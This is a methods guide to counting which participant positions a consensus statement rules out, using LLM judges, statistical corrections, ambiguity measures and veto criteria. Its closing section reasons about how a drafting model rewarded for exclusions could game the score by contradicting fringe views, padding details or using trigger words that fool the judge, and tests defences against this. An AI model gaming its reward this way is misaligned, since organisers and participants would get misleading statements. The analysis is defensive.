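| 2 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 75% |
| 8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 38% |
| 14.5 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 21% |
| 30 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 20.5 | 5% |

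The judge is equally accurate in every row, but most of its flags are false when exclusions are rare, as with the police rules. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. If a vague statement gets five flags, probably only one or two are right.

Like random flips, these errors raise low counts and lower high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two effects balance when the true rate is f / (f + 1 − d), which is 22% here, or about 9 of the 40 positions.

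### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the exclusion test, let q be the share of positions the judge flags and r the share the statement actually rules out.

1. Correct flags make up d × r of the pool, and false flags make up f × (1 − r).
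2. So q = d × r + f × (1 − r).
3. Collecting the terms in r gives q − f = r × (d − f).
4. Dividing by d − f gives the corrected rate:

r = (q − f) / (d − f)

For the definite statement, the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10) = 0.364, or about 14.5 of the 40 positions. For the vague statement, the numerator is 0.10 − 0.10, so the corrected count is zero. The correction widens the gap between the two statements from 8 positions to about 14.5.

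The corrected count doesn't show which positions are excluded. For the definite statement, the calculation implies that about 9.5 of the 12 flags are right and that the judge missed about five exclusions, but someone has to read the pairs to find out which flags are right and which exclusions were missed.

A corrected count of zero doesn't prove that the statement excludes nothing. If the vague statement truly excluded six positions, the judge would still flag four or fewer about one time in twelve, assuming its errors are independent.

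The formula fails if d equals f, because the denominator is zero. The judge then flags excluded and non-excluded positions equally often, so the true rate can't be estimated from the number of flags. If d is only slightly larger than f, a small error in any of the three inputs produces a large error in the result.

The corrected rate can also be impossible: with three flags instead of four, the vague statement's would be −4.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) treats results below 0 or above 1 as a sign that the error rates are incompatible with the observed share. In a small pool, chance alone can cause a slightly negative result, which the analyst should report as zero, along with the original figure. A strongly negative result suggests that the error rates are wrong for this statement.

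### Measuring the judge's error rates

To estimate d and f, people label a random sample of pairs from the same deliberation without seeing the judge's labels. Suppose they label 140 pairs and find 40 exclusions. If the judge flagged 26 of those 40 and 10 of the other 100, then d is 26/40 = 0.65 and f is 10/100 = 0.10.

This sample is too small to estimate the rates precisely. The 95% interval for d runs from about 0.50 to 0.78, and the one for f from about 0.06 to 0.17. The definite statement's corrected count would be about 16 if f were 0.06 and about 11 if f were 0.17. Estimating d to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 true exclusions, and estimating f to within 5 points takes about 140 non-excluded pairs. If only 5% of pairs are exclusions, a random sample would need about 1,800 pairs to include 90 exclusions.

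Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how much a small sample matters. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of the uncertainty arose because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom had tested positive.

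Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That example is unusually favourable because the flagged share equals the false-alarm rate, which makes the corrected rate zero and cuts off the lower half of the interval. For the definite statement's rate of 36%, 200 labels split equally between exclusions and non-exclusions would give an interval from about 27% to 46%, even in a very large pool. Narrowing that interval to 10 points would take almost 700 labels.

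To save effort, an analyst might label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged pairs. This is a good way to find exclusions, but it overstates how well the judge detects them. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a program that searches 1,100 patient records for a disease. It flags 100 patients, and reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records.

| | Reviewers find the disease | In the full set |
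|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 of 50 | 98 of 100 |
| Not flagged | 3 of 50 | 60 of 1,000 |

In the sample, the program detected 49 of the 52 cases, or 94%. But each unflagged record in the sample represents 20 records in the full set, while each flagged record represents two. With these weights applied, the program detected 98 of 158 cases, or 62%.

The last column also gives the total number of cases directly, as 98 + 60. An analyst who samples both groups from the statement's own pairs can calculate the total this way, without d or f.

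### When to use the human labels directly

The correction is not much use for a pool of only 40 positions. With 200 labels for estimating the error rates, the formula from Edwards and colleagues gives the definite statement a 95% interval of 9% to 64%, or 4 to 26 positions. The formula assumes the 40 positions are a random draw from a larger set, but treating them as the whole pool only narrows the interval to about 5 to 24 positions. People could instead label all 80 pairs for the two statements, which is less work than labelling 200 other pairs to calibrate the judge.

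For a large pool, Lee and colleagues compare using human labels to measure the judge's error rates and correct its count with using the same number of labels, from a random sample, to estimate the true rate directly. By their formula, direct estimation has half the variance of correction when the judge has d = 0.65 and f = 0.10 and the true rate is 36%. For a judge with the rates that Baker and colleagues' Screen-Confirm system had on police rules (d = 0.885 and f = 0.12), correction has the lower variance at a true rate of 36%, but not at 5%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for correction to beat direct estimation.

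The two sources can also be combined. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a method called PPI++, which starts with the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = h + λ × (q − s)

Here h is the share of a random sample that people mark as excluded, s is the share of that sample that the judge flags, and q is the share of the whole pool that it flags. The weight λ is larger for a more accurate judge and falls towards zero for a poor one, in which case the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Suppose people label 200 of 10,000 positions and mark 35% of the 200 as excluded, while the judge flags 28% of the sample and 30% of the pool. With the example judge, λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 0.35 + 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.362, or 36.2%. Its variance is about a third lower than with the human labels alone.

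### Error rates from elsewhere

Using published detection rates requires no new labels, but there is little reason to expect the same error rates on participants' opinions. With the police-rule rates, the corrected count for the definite statement's 12 flags would be about 9 exclusions instead of 14.5.

Even within one deliberation, the judge may detect the exclusions of one statement more reliably than those of another. Suppose two drafts each exclude 12 of the 40 positions. Draft A's conflicts are mostly about numbers, and the judge detects 80% of them. Draft B's conflicts depend on background knowledge, and the judge detects 50%. With a false-alarm rate of 10% for both, the judge flags about 12.4 positions for A and 8.8 for B. Applying the average detection rate of 65% to both drafts gives corrected counts of 15.3 and 8.7. The correction nearly doubles the apparent gap between two drafts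 that exclude the same number of positions.

When two statements share the same error rates, the difference between their corrected rates is

(q_A − q_B) / (d − f)

If d is larger than f, the correction therefore increases the difference but doesn't change which statement ranks higher, so it can't fix a raw order that is wrong.

Fiedler found an extreme case when an LLM judge, Mistral Large, marked two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the first model, where d − f was 0.09, than for the second, where it was 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but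 made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead.

On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction produced a false lead of 8.9 points. The interval for the difference in the judge's measured quality between the two models included zero. Such a check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, so narrow differences between statements need particular caution.

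### Comparing two statements on the same pool

The only uncertainty about which statement excludes more of these 40 positions comes from the labels, and people can remove most of it by checking the pairs. An interval based on the choice of participants helps judge whether the difference would probably remain if other people from the same population had taken part. This assumes that the participants resemble a random sample of that population.

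Suppose each of the ten participants wrote four positions, and the judge flagged them as follows.

| Participant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite statement | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Vague statement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

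The raw rates differ by 20 percentage points. When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question. Statements tested on the same pool can be compared the same way. Some positions tend to be flagged whatever the statement, and taking differences cancels this out. If three positions are flagged for both statements, the standard error of the difference falls from 8.8 points for separate samples to 7.3 for paired ones.

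But this calculation treats the 40 positions as independent. Someone who wants to keep the voting age at 18 may write four positions that all conflict with the definite statement. Miller found a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Allowing for these clusters of questions tripled the standard error on one test.

The remedy is to treat each participant as a cluster. The analyst subtracts the average difference of 0.8 flags from each participant's difference, squares the results, adds them up, takes the square root of the sum and divides it by the 40 positions. This gives the clustered standard error, which is 9.9 points in this example. Ignoring the clusters gives a 95% interval from 6 to 34 points, which excludes zero. Using the ten participants' differences and a standard adjustment for small samples (the t-distribution) gives an interval from −4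 to 44 points, which includes zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual normal approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when they are clustered.

For corrected rates, resampling is easier than deriving a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach to estimate how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. It resampled whole papers and redrew the judge's error rates 10,000 times. For two statements, the steps are:

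1. Draw ten participants at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all of each person's positions and the labels for both statements.
2. Draw a new hand-labelled sample from the original one in the same way, and recalculate d and f for each statement.
3. Correct both rates and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

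Drawing individual pairs instead of participants would wrongly treat one person's positions as independent again. Drawing the two statements' labels separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

### What a group of five can show

Resampling works badly with very few people. *Network Cluster-Robust Inference* (2021) describes a sign-change test designed for a small number of clusters. If neither statement tends to exclude more, each participant's difference is about as likely to be negative as positive. The analyst tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences and checks how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

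In the example, only five participants have a nonzero difference, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations that matter. Four of them give a total of at least 8 in either direction, so the p-value is 4/32, or 12.5%. These data are not strong evidence that the definite statement would exclude more in the wider population.

For a group of five, the largest size in the Habermas Machine experiments, the smallest possible p-value on this two-sided test is 2/32, or 6.25%. The result would miss the usual 5% threshold even if the definite statement excluded more of every member's positions. With six people, the smallest possible p-value is about 3%. Asking the five to write more positions would not lower the minimum, because it depends on the number of people.

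A group of five is enough to establish which of its own members' positions a statement rules out. If careful readers agree that the statement contradicts positions written by three members, no p-value is necessary. This finding doesn't show how often the statement would contradict other people's views, or whether the system that drafted it usually writes definite statements. Testing a drafting system requires many groups, and the analyst should resample whole groups because all the members of a group are responding to the same statement.

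### What to report

Readers need enough detail to check the count and repeat it. Several of these items are adapted from Fiedler's checklist for studies that use LLM judges.

- The full text of each statement and the pool, with an anonymous code for the author of each position.
- The criterion for exclusion, the unit of counting, and the judge's name, version and prompt.
- The raw count and rate for each statement, along with the numbers of positions and participants.
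- Every flagged position, with the conflicting words, and a note of whether a person confirmed or rejected the flag. The list should also include any exclusions that people found and the judge missed.
- The detection and false-alarm rates for each statement, as fractions such as 26/40, and how the analyst chose the hand-labelled sample.
- The corrected count and its interval, the method used, and any result below zero or above the size of the pool before rounding.
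- For a comparison, the paired difference, its interval, and whether the analyst resampled participants or groups.

The list of flagged positions matters most for a small group. Two statements can both have a count of five even if one contradicts five versions of a single demand and the other contradicts five people's separate proposals. Participants can also use the list to point out a position that the judge misread.

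## Interpreting the count and using it to choose statements

Organisers choosing between drafts need both the exclusion count and a vote, because the draft with the highest count may be one that nobody wants, and the most popular draft may not rule out any participant's position.

### Four combinations of exclusion and endorsement

In an invented group of ten, four people want a voting age of 16 for every election, four want to keep it at 18, and two want it lowered to 16 for local elections only. All ten also wrote that schools should teach every pupil how elections work. The table shows how five draft statements might perform. A participant counts as excluded if the draft contradicts anything they wrote.

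| Exclusion | Endorsement | Draft | Participants excluded | Participants who endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for local elections and keep it at 18 for all others. | 8 | 8 |
| High | Low | Parliament should raise the voting age to 21 for all elections. | 10 | 0 |
| Low | High | Schools should teach every pupil how elections work. | 0 | 10 |
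| Low | High | Young people deserve a say in the decisions that shape their future. | 0 | 8 |
| Low | Low | The voting age raises important questions that deserve further study. | 0 | 2 |

The first draft is a compromise. It contradicts what eight people wrote, yet eight people endorsed it, so at least six endorsed a draft that contradicts their own position. They may have changed their minds or decided that getting part of what they wanted was enough.

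High scores on both measures don't always mean that people compromised. If seven people want 16 for every election and three want 18, a statement in favour of 16 could exclude three people and win seven votes without anyone compromising. The analyst should compare each person's vote with the labels for their positions rather than look only at the totals.

A drafting system may have to plan ahead to find a compromise. Blair and Larson note that a method that picks the most agreeable next word may choose uninformative, noncommittal words. A method that looks several words ahead can accept a controversial opening if a later qualification makes the whole sentence acceptable. In the table's first draft, "Parliament should lower the voting age to 16" would put off four people if the sentence ended there.

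The call for a voting age of 21 has the highest count in the table and no support. A draft with high exclusion and low endorsement is more often one faction's demand. The call for further study scores low on both measures because it settles nothing, and participants who came for a decision vote against it. A definite statement can also score low on both if it concerns something the group doesn't care about, such as the opening hours of polling stations.

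The two drafts with low exclusion and high endorsement are the hardest to distinguish by their scores. The "affirms" label separates them, because the draft about schools affirms a position that all ten people wrote, while the draft about young people affirms nothing. A text that affirms nothing could still be definite, so it needs another check, such as reference positions or one of the two methods below.

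### Scoring specificity

One option is to score how specific the text is, which doesn't require a pool of positions. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agora* with a scale they adapted from research on American state laws.

| Score | What the statement contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aspiration that anyone could share | We should make the economy better. |
| 1 | A direction, without details | Minimum wage should be raised. |
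| 2 | At least one number, threshold or condition | Raise the minimum wage to $15. |
| 3 | Several details, often including who pays or enforces | Raise it to $18, tax the richest 1% to pay for it, and help small businesses with the cost. |

On this scale, the draft about young people would score 0, and a text that sets the opening hours of every polling station would score at least 2. A language model can apply the scale fairly reliably. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with two human coders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but the comparison used only 12 statements.

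A specificity score can't replace the exclusion count. "The minimum wage should be abolished" would score 1 because it gives only a direction, but it contradicts everyone who proposed a minimum wage at any level. The detailed text about polling stations may contradict nobody.

The study also shows what people do when their only aim is to increase support. In it, 44 university students used Agora, a training tool, to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. GPT-4.1 used interviews with 90 people to predict how strongly each would support a policy, and the students revised their drafts to raise the total predicted support. Some students could hear why each person agreed or disagreed, while the others saw only the distribution of support.

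Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. A model made these predictions, and the interviewees never voted on the final policies. The students who heard the reasons wrote somewhat higher-quality statements, mainly because they acknowledged other perspectives more often. Average specificity was similar in the two groups (1.68 and 1.57), so the experiment doesn't show that vague and specific statements are equally popular. But one student who saw only the distribution described, in an interview, adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself".

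### Asking what a statement permits

A more direct check is to ask people what a text would allow in practice. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this into a measure called DELTA. Raters read a rule or recommendation and a concrete case, then answer two yes-or-no questions: does the text permit the case, and does it prohibit the case? Let q be 1 if the rater says it permits the case and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if the rater says it prohibits the case and 0 otherwise. The rater's judgment is

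(q + 1 − p) / 2

This gives 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 if the rater answers no to both questions. For example, a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself, but some raters may hesitate to say it permits this.

If x is the average judgment of all the raters, then the disagreement about that case is

4 × x × (1 − x)

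This value is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 if the average answer is exactly one half. The DELTA score is its average over all cases.

In an invented example, ten raters judge whether the text about young people deserving a say permits Parliament to leave the voting age at 18. Five say it permits this, three say it prohibits it, and two say neither. Scoring these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.6, so the disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The two raters who say neither contribute 0.20 of this, and differences between raters contribute the other 0.76.

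The next table gives invented average judgments for three texts and two cases.

| Text | Parliament lowers the age to 16 for every election | Parliament leaves the age at 18 | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Young people deserve a say in the decisions that shape their future. | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Parliament may set the voting age at any level it likes. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

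Everyone agrees that the last text permits anything, so it is unambiguous but commits Parliament to nothing. A low DELTA score is therefore not evidence of commitment. The average judgments are better evidence, since a value near 0 shows that readers agree the text rules the case out.

A high score can also mislead. If every rater says that a text neither permits nor prohibits a case, every judgment is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1, the maximum. A clear text about opening hours could get this score if the cases were about the voting age. Analysts should choose cases on the statement's subject and report the two parts of the score separately.

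### How well simulated raters work

Asking many people about many cases is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a simulated version. GPT-5 receives two alternative texts and writes cases that comply with one and violate the other, which draws attention to the details on which the texts differ. It also invents pairs of raters with opposing interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers the questions from each rater's point of view. The team chose a model that doesn't reason before answering because reasoning tends to make the simulated raters' answers too similar.

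To test this version, the team wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a rule based on the legal test for incitement. The cases were 20 real campus controversies. For each policy, 10 Republicans, 10 Democrats and 10 independents, all American adults, judged all 20 cases. The team told them to apply the policy as a referee would and ignore whether they liked it.

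The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, which is moderate, but 20 policies are too few to measure it precisely. If they were a random sample of such policies, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.76. The simpler alternatives did worse. A measure based on how concrete the words were had little relation to the human scores. Asking language models to rate ambiguity directly produced only a weak correlation, and telling them to imagine how people would disagree about particular cases didn't fix this.

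Direct ratings did even worse on 20 texts about Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, which the team designed to make them fail. Ten texts sounded vague but referred to something both camps would recognise in the same way. The other ten sounded exact but depended on a disputed idea. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, whereas the direct ratings put the texts in almost the reverse order. Because the team designed both the texts and the raters' outlooks to produce this disagreement, the test shows a weakness in direct ratings but gives little evidence of how often it matters. The team doesn't claim that DELTA would pass a test designed to make it fail.

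One of the study's prompts gives an exact-sounding example, that new commercial developments "must achieve net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion". A developer who pays for a forest abroad to offset a building's emissions could claim to comply, and an environmental campaigner could disagree. An LLM judge might decide that the text excludes the developer's position when many readers would not. When an exclusion depends on a single term such as "net-zero", it is useful to check it by asking people about a few concrete cases.

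### Whether ambiguity wins support

Dong and colleagues did not find that vague wording brings opposing sides together, although they expected to and people often defend it on those grounds. They first looked at four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. One was about regulating Uber in Taiwan, and three were about Austrian climate policy on energy, housing, and production and consumption. Pol.is had divided the voters in each consultation into two groups with different voting patterns. They measured a statement's cross-group support as the agreement rate in whichever group liked it less.

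None of the four consultations had a stable positive link between ambiguity and cross-group support, whether the team set a higher or lower minimum for how many people had voted on a statement. In the energy consultation, more ambiguous statements tended to have less cross-group support, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of these minimums. The other three showed no consistent relationship.

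The team then analysed winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, using only the 203 discussions in which members had initially disagreed. The more ambiguous the statement, the fewer people strongly agreed with it. The combined share who slightly agreed or were neutral rose by about as much as the share who strongly agreed fell. The share who disagreed changed little, so ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

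These results make it less likely that ambiguity explains the popularity of a statement with a zero count, but they don't rule it out. The studies are observational, and the team didn't adjust for other differences between statements, such as length. The Habermas Machine statements had all won a vote, so the comparison leaves out the drafts that participants liked least. All the ambiguity scores for these datasets came from simulated raters, and nobody checked them against human judgments on the same texts. The simulated raters also weren't always well matched to the subject, since one who rated the British statements on prisons was a homeowner in Michigan.

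The Pol.is and Habermas Machine results may seem to conflict with the Agora students' experience that masking a statement's meaning raised its score. This may be because vagueness raises the support that models predict more than it raises support among voters, which would fit the bias towards generic statements that Boehmer and colleagues observed. Until someone tests this directly, organisers should use real votes to measure endorsement, especially when comparing vague and definite drafts.

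### Which people a statement excludes

Two statements can exclude the same number of people but affect the group very differently. In an invented council consultation, 14 participants live in town and 6 live in villages. All six villagers wrote that their polling stations should stay open, and participants from both places disagree about opening hours.

| Statement | Town residents excluded | Villagers excluded | Total |
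|---|---|---|---|
| Every polling station should open from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. | 4 of 14 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 20 |
| The council should close every village polling station. | 0 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 20 |

The statement on opening hours contradicts about the same share of each group, whereas the other contradicts every villager and nobody else. The analyst should therefore report the exclusion rate for each group that shares a position or interest. The analyst should choose these groups before the drafts are written, since almost any six people have something in common if one looks for it afterwards.

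Chooi and colleagues propose a criterion, the proportional veto core, that also accounts for how strongly the excluded people object. The six villagers are 30% of the group, so they can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. If they all rank the draft that would close their polling stations last of ten, they prefer 90% of the drafts to it and can block it. The six people who want different opening hours probably share fewer preferences, so they are less likely to be able to block the other statement.

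Chooi and colleagues also measure how far a statement is from passing this test. They add each coalition's share of the participants to the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to the statement, then subtract one. The statement's critical epsilon is the largest result for any coalition, or zero if no result is positive. A smaller value means the statement is closer to common ground.

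This gives a way to avoid the result in the earlier example, in which five people discussed the voting age and the vague text won. Two wanted 16 for every election, two wanted 18, and one wanted 16 for local elections only. Everyone ranked their own text first and the vague text second. Suppose the four who wanted the same age for every election ranked the local-elections text third.

| Text | Coalition with the strongest case | Critical epsilon | People excluded |
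|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None can block it | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| 16 for local elections only | Four people prefer the vague text: 4/5 + 1/4 − 1 | 0.05 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 for every election | At least the two who rank it last: 2/5 + 3/4 − 1 | At least 0.15 | 3 of 5 |
| 18 for all elections | At least the two who rank it last: 2/5 + 3/4 − 1 | At least 0.15 | 3 of 5 |

Under the strict rule, only the vague text survives. If the organisers accept a critical epsilon of up to 0.1, the local-elections text also survives, and it excludes more people than any other. Choosing the surviving text with the highest exclusion count would therefore select a definite compromise. But four of the five people prefer the vague text, so the organisers would have to justify giving commitment that much weight.

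The result also depends on which alternatives are on the list. Adding two more vague drafts that everyone ranks next to the original would raise the critical epsilon of the local-elections text from 0.05 to 0.30, because the four people who object to it would then all prefer half of the list. Chooi and colleagues stress that participants need to find the source of the alternatives broadly acceptable. In their experiments with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, common voting rules such as Schulze sometimes chose statements with a high critical epsilon, whereas statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually had low values. Those values were higher when the model was poorly matched to the population. The experiments did not measure what the statements ruled out.

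### Recording the minority's wording

A group can adopt a definite statement and still publish the position it rejected. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose this for the written principles that developers use to train AI models. Each provision would have one of three labels:

- **Settled:** the group agrees on the text, with no serious objection.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after deliberating. The document contains a primary version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who proposed each version and why.
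- **Underdetermined:** the group deliberately leaves the question open, for example because laws differ between countries.

The minority version has the same standing in the document as the primary one. To prevent people from using the "contested" label to avoid difficult decisions, anyone who proposes the label has to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from a section of the community rather than from individuals, and is about values rather than facts. The same people should draft both versions, because the minority position can lose the argument if somebody else words it carelessly.

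The proposal would be easy to adapt to consensus statements, because the list of excluded positions already shows which minority versions the group might need. If the main text calls for a voting age of 16 for every election, the minority version could be "Until schools teach politics properly, the voting age for general elections should stay at 18." The "underdetermined" label would also distinguish a question the group deliberately left open from a vague sentence that hides the disagreement.

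The analyst should calculate the exclusion count from only the main text, because a judge who reads the two versions as one statement may decide that it contradicts itself, or that it merely describes two opinions and excludes neither.

Beltoft and colleagues also point out that written minority positions let analysts check whether the same group always loses. An analyst could add up the exclusions for each group over a year of consultations. If villagers lose on polling stations, buses and school places, the pattern might look unreasonable even though each decision looks reasonable alone. The team's simulation tested whether the drafting process could withstand participants with bad intentions, not whether recording dissent makes people more willing to accept a result.

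### What a model would write if rewarded for exclusions

A developer could train a drafting model to maximise the exclusion count, or generate many drafts and keep the one with the highest count. The rest of this section considers what might happen, based on reasoning rather than experiments. The closest evidence is from Agora, where some students masked the meaning of their statements to raise a different score.

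**Contradicting fringe views.** Suppose one person in a group of 40 wants ten-year-olds to vote and another wants only homeowners to vote. The statement "Nobody under 12 should vote, and nobody should need to own a home to vote" excludes both positions and would probably be popular. It doesn't address whether the voting age should be 16 or 18, which most of the group disagrees about. A model could exclude many such fringe positions without settling the main dispute.

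**Adding needless details.** A stronger statement never excludes fewer positions, so a model rewarded for exclusions is never penalized for adding requirements. The model could call for a voting age of 16, then specify Sunday voting, a 6 a.m. start and paper ballots. Each detail may contradict somebody's position, even if nobody considers it important.

If a classifier associates "not" and "never" with contradiction, a model could raise its score by writing that Parliament "must never ignore the young and must not delay", which sounds forceful but leaves the voting age open. The model doesn't need information about the classifier's weakness for this to occur, because drafts that happen to contain such words will get higher scores.

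Selecting the best of many drafts creates a similar problem, even without training. The Habermas Machine samples 16 candidates at a time. Suppose all 16 exclude no positions, and the judge wrongly flags each of 40 positions with 10% probability. The average draft will get four false flags, but if the errors are independent, the highest-scoring draft will get seven or more about 80% of the time.

### Testing the defences

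Organisers could keep part of the pool hidden from the drafting model and calculate the count only from the hidden positions. This works best against needless details added to raise the count. If the model specifies a 6 a.m. start because one visible position calls for 8 a.m., that detail will usually rule out no hidden positions. A commitment on the main dispute should rule out a similar share of both pools. But hiding positions doesn't prevent the model from using wording that makes the judge report a conflict with almost any text, or from raising the count by ruling out fringe views, which may appear in both pools.

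Withholding some opinions from the model is also less fair, because the model can't take them into account. In a group of five, hiding two people's positions would leave those two out of the group's statement. For small groups, it is better to develop the drafting system on earlier consultations, then give it every opinion in the new one but not the score.

A second judge can catch trigger words and lucky drafts. If the winning draft has seven false flags and an independent judge also has a 10% false-alarm rate, that judge will confirm only 0.7 of them on average. If the judges share the same weaknesses, many more false flags will remain. Requiring both judges to agree also loses real exclusions. Two independent judges that each detect 65% of them will both flag only 42%, so it's better to use the second judge to decide which flags a person should check. Neither judge helps against fringe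 views or needless details, because those exclusions are real.

An endorsement floor removes drafts that too few people accept, such as the call for a voting age of 21. A simple majority isn't enough, since the 14 town residents could approve closing all the village polling stations. Requiring at least half of each group to endorse the draft would prevent this. Requiring everyone's approval would be too strict, because one person could block any definite statement, which might leave only the vague text.

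The floor should use real votes. Blair and Larson tested whether a language model could predict how 42 people rated statements on abortion from the opinions they had written. The predictions improved when the model saw more of each person's opinion, but their correlation with the actual ratings remained fairly low even with the full text. A floor based on such predictions could let through drafts that people would reject.

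| Tactic | Hidden positions | Second judge | Endorsement floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting fringe views | Little help | No help | No help |
| Adding needless details | Helps | No help | Helps if people dislike the details |
| Using trigger words | Little help | Helps if it makes different mistakes | Little help |

None of the three defences stops a model from contradicting fringe views. The analyst can deal with this by counting only positions on questions that divide the group. For example, in a group of 40, a position might count only if at least four people hold it and at least four others hold a position that contradicts it. The homeowner's view would then add nothing to the score, while a statement in favour of 16 would still get credit for contradicting those who want 18. The analyst should set the threshold before seeing any drafts, but still publish the exclusions that fall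 below it.

Even with these defences, it's safer not to train the drafting model on the exclusion count. Organisers can ask for several drafts that take definite positions, remove any that contradict themselves or fall below the endorsement floor in any group, and compare the rest by how many people they exclude on the disputed questions. Before the final vote, participants should see a list of the positions each remaining draft rules out, so that those who endorse a draft know which of their positions they are giving up. If a draft's list is empty, participants can ask whether they have agreed on anything or need a firmer text.
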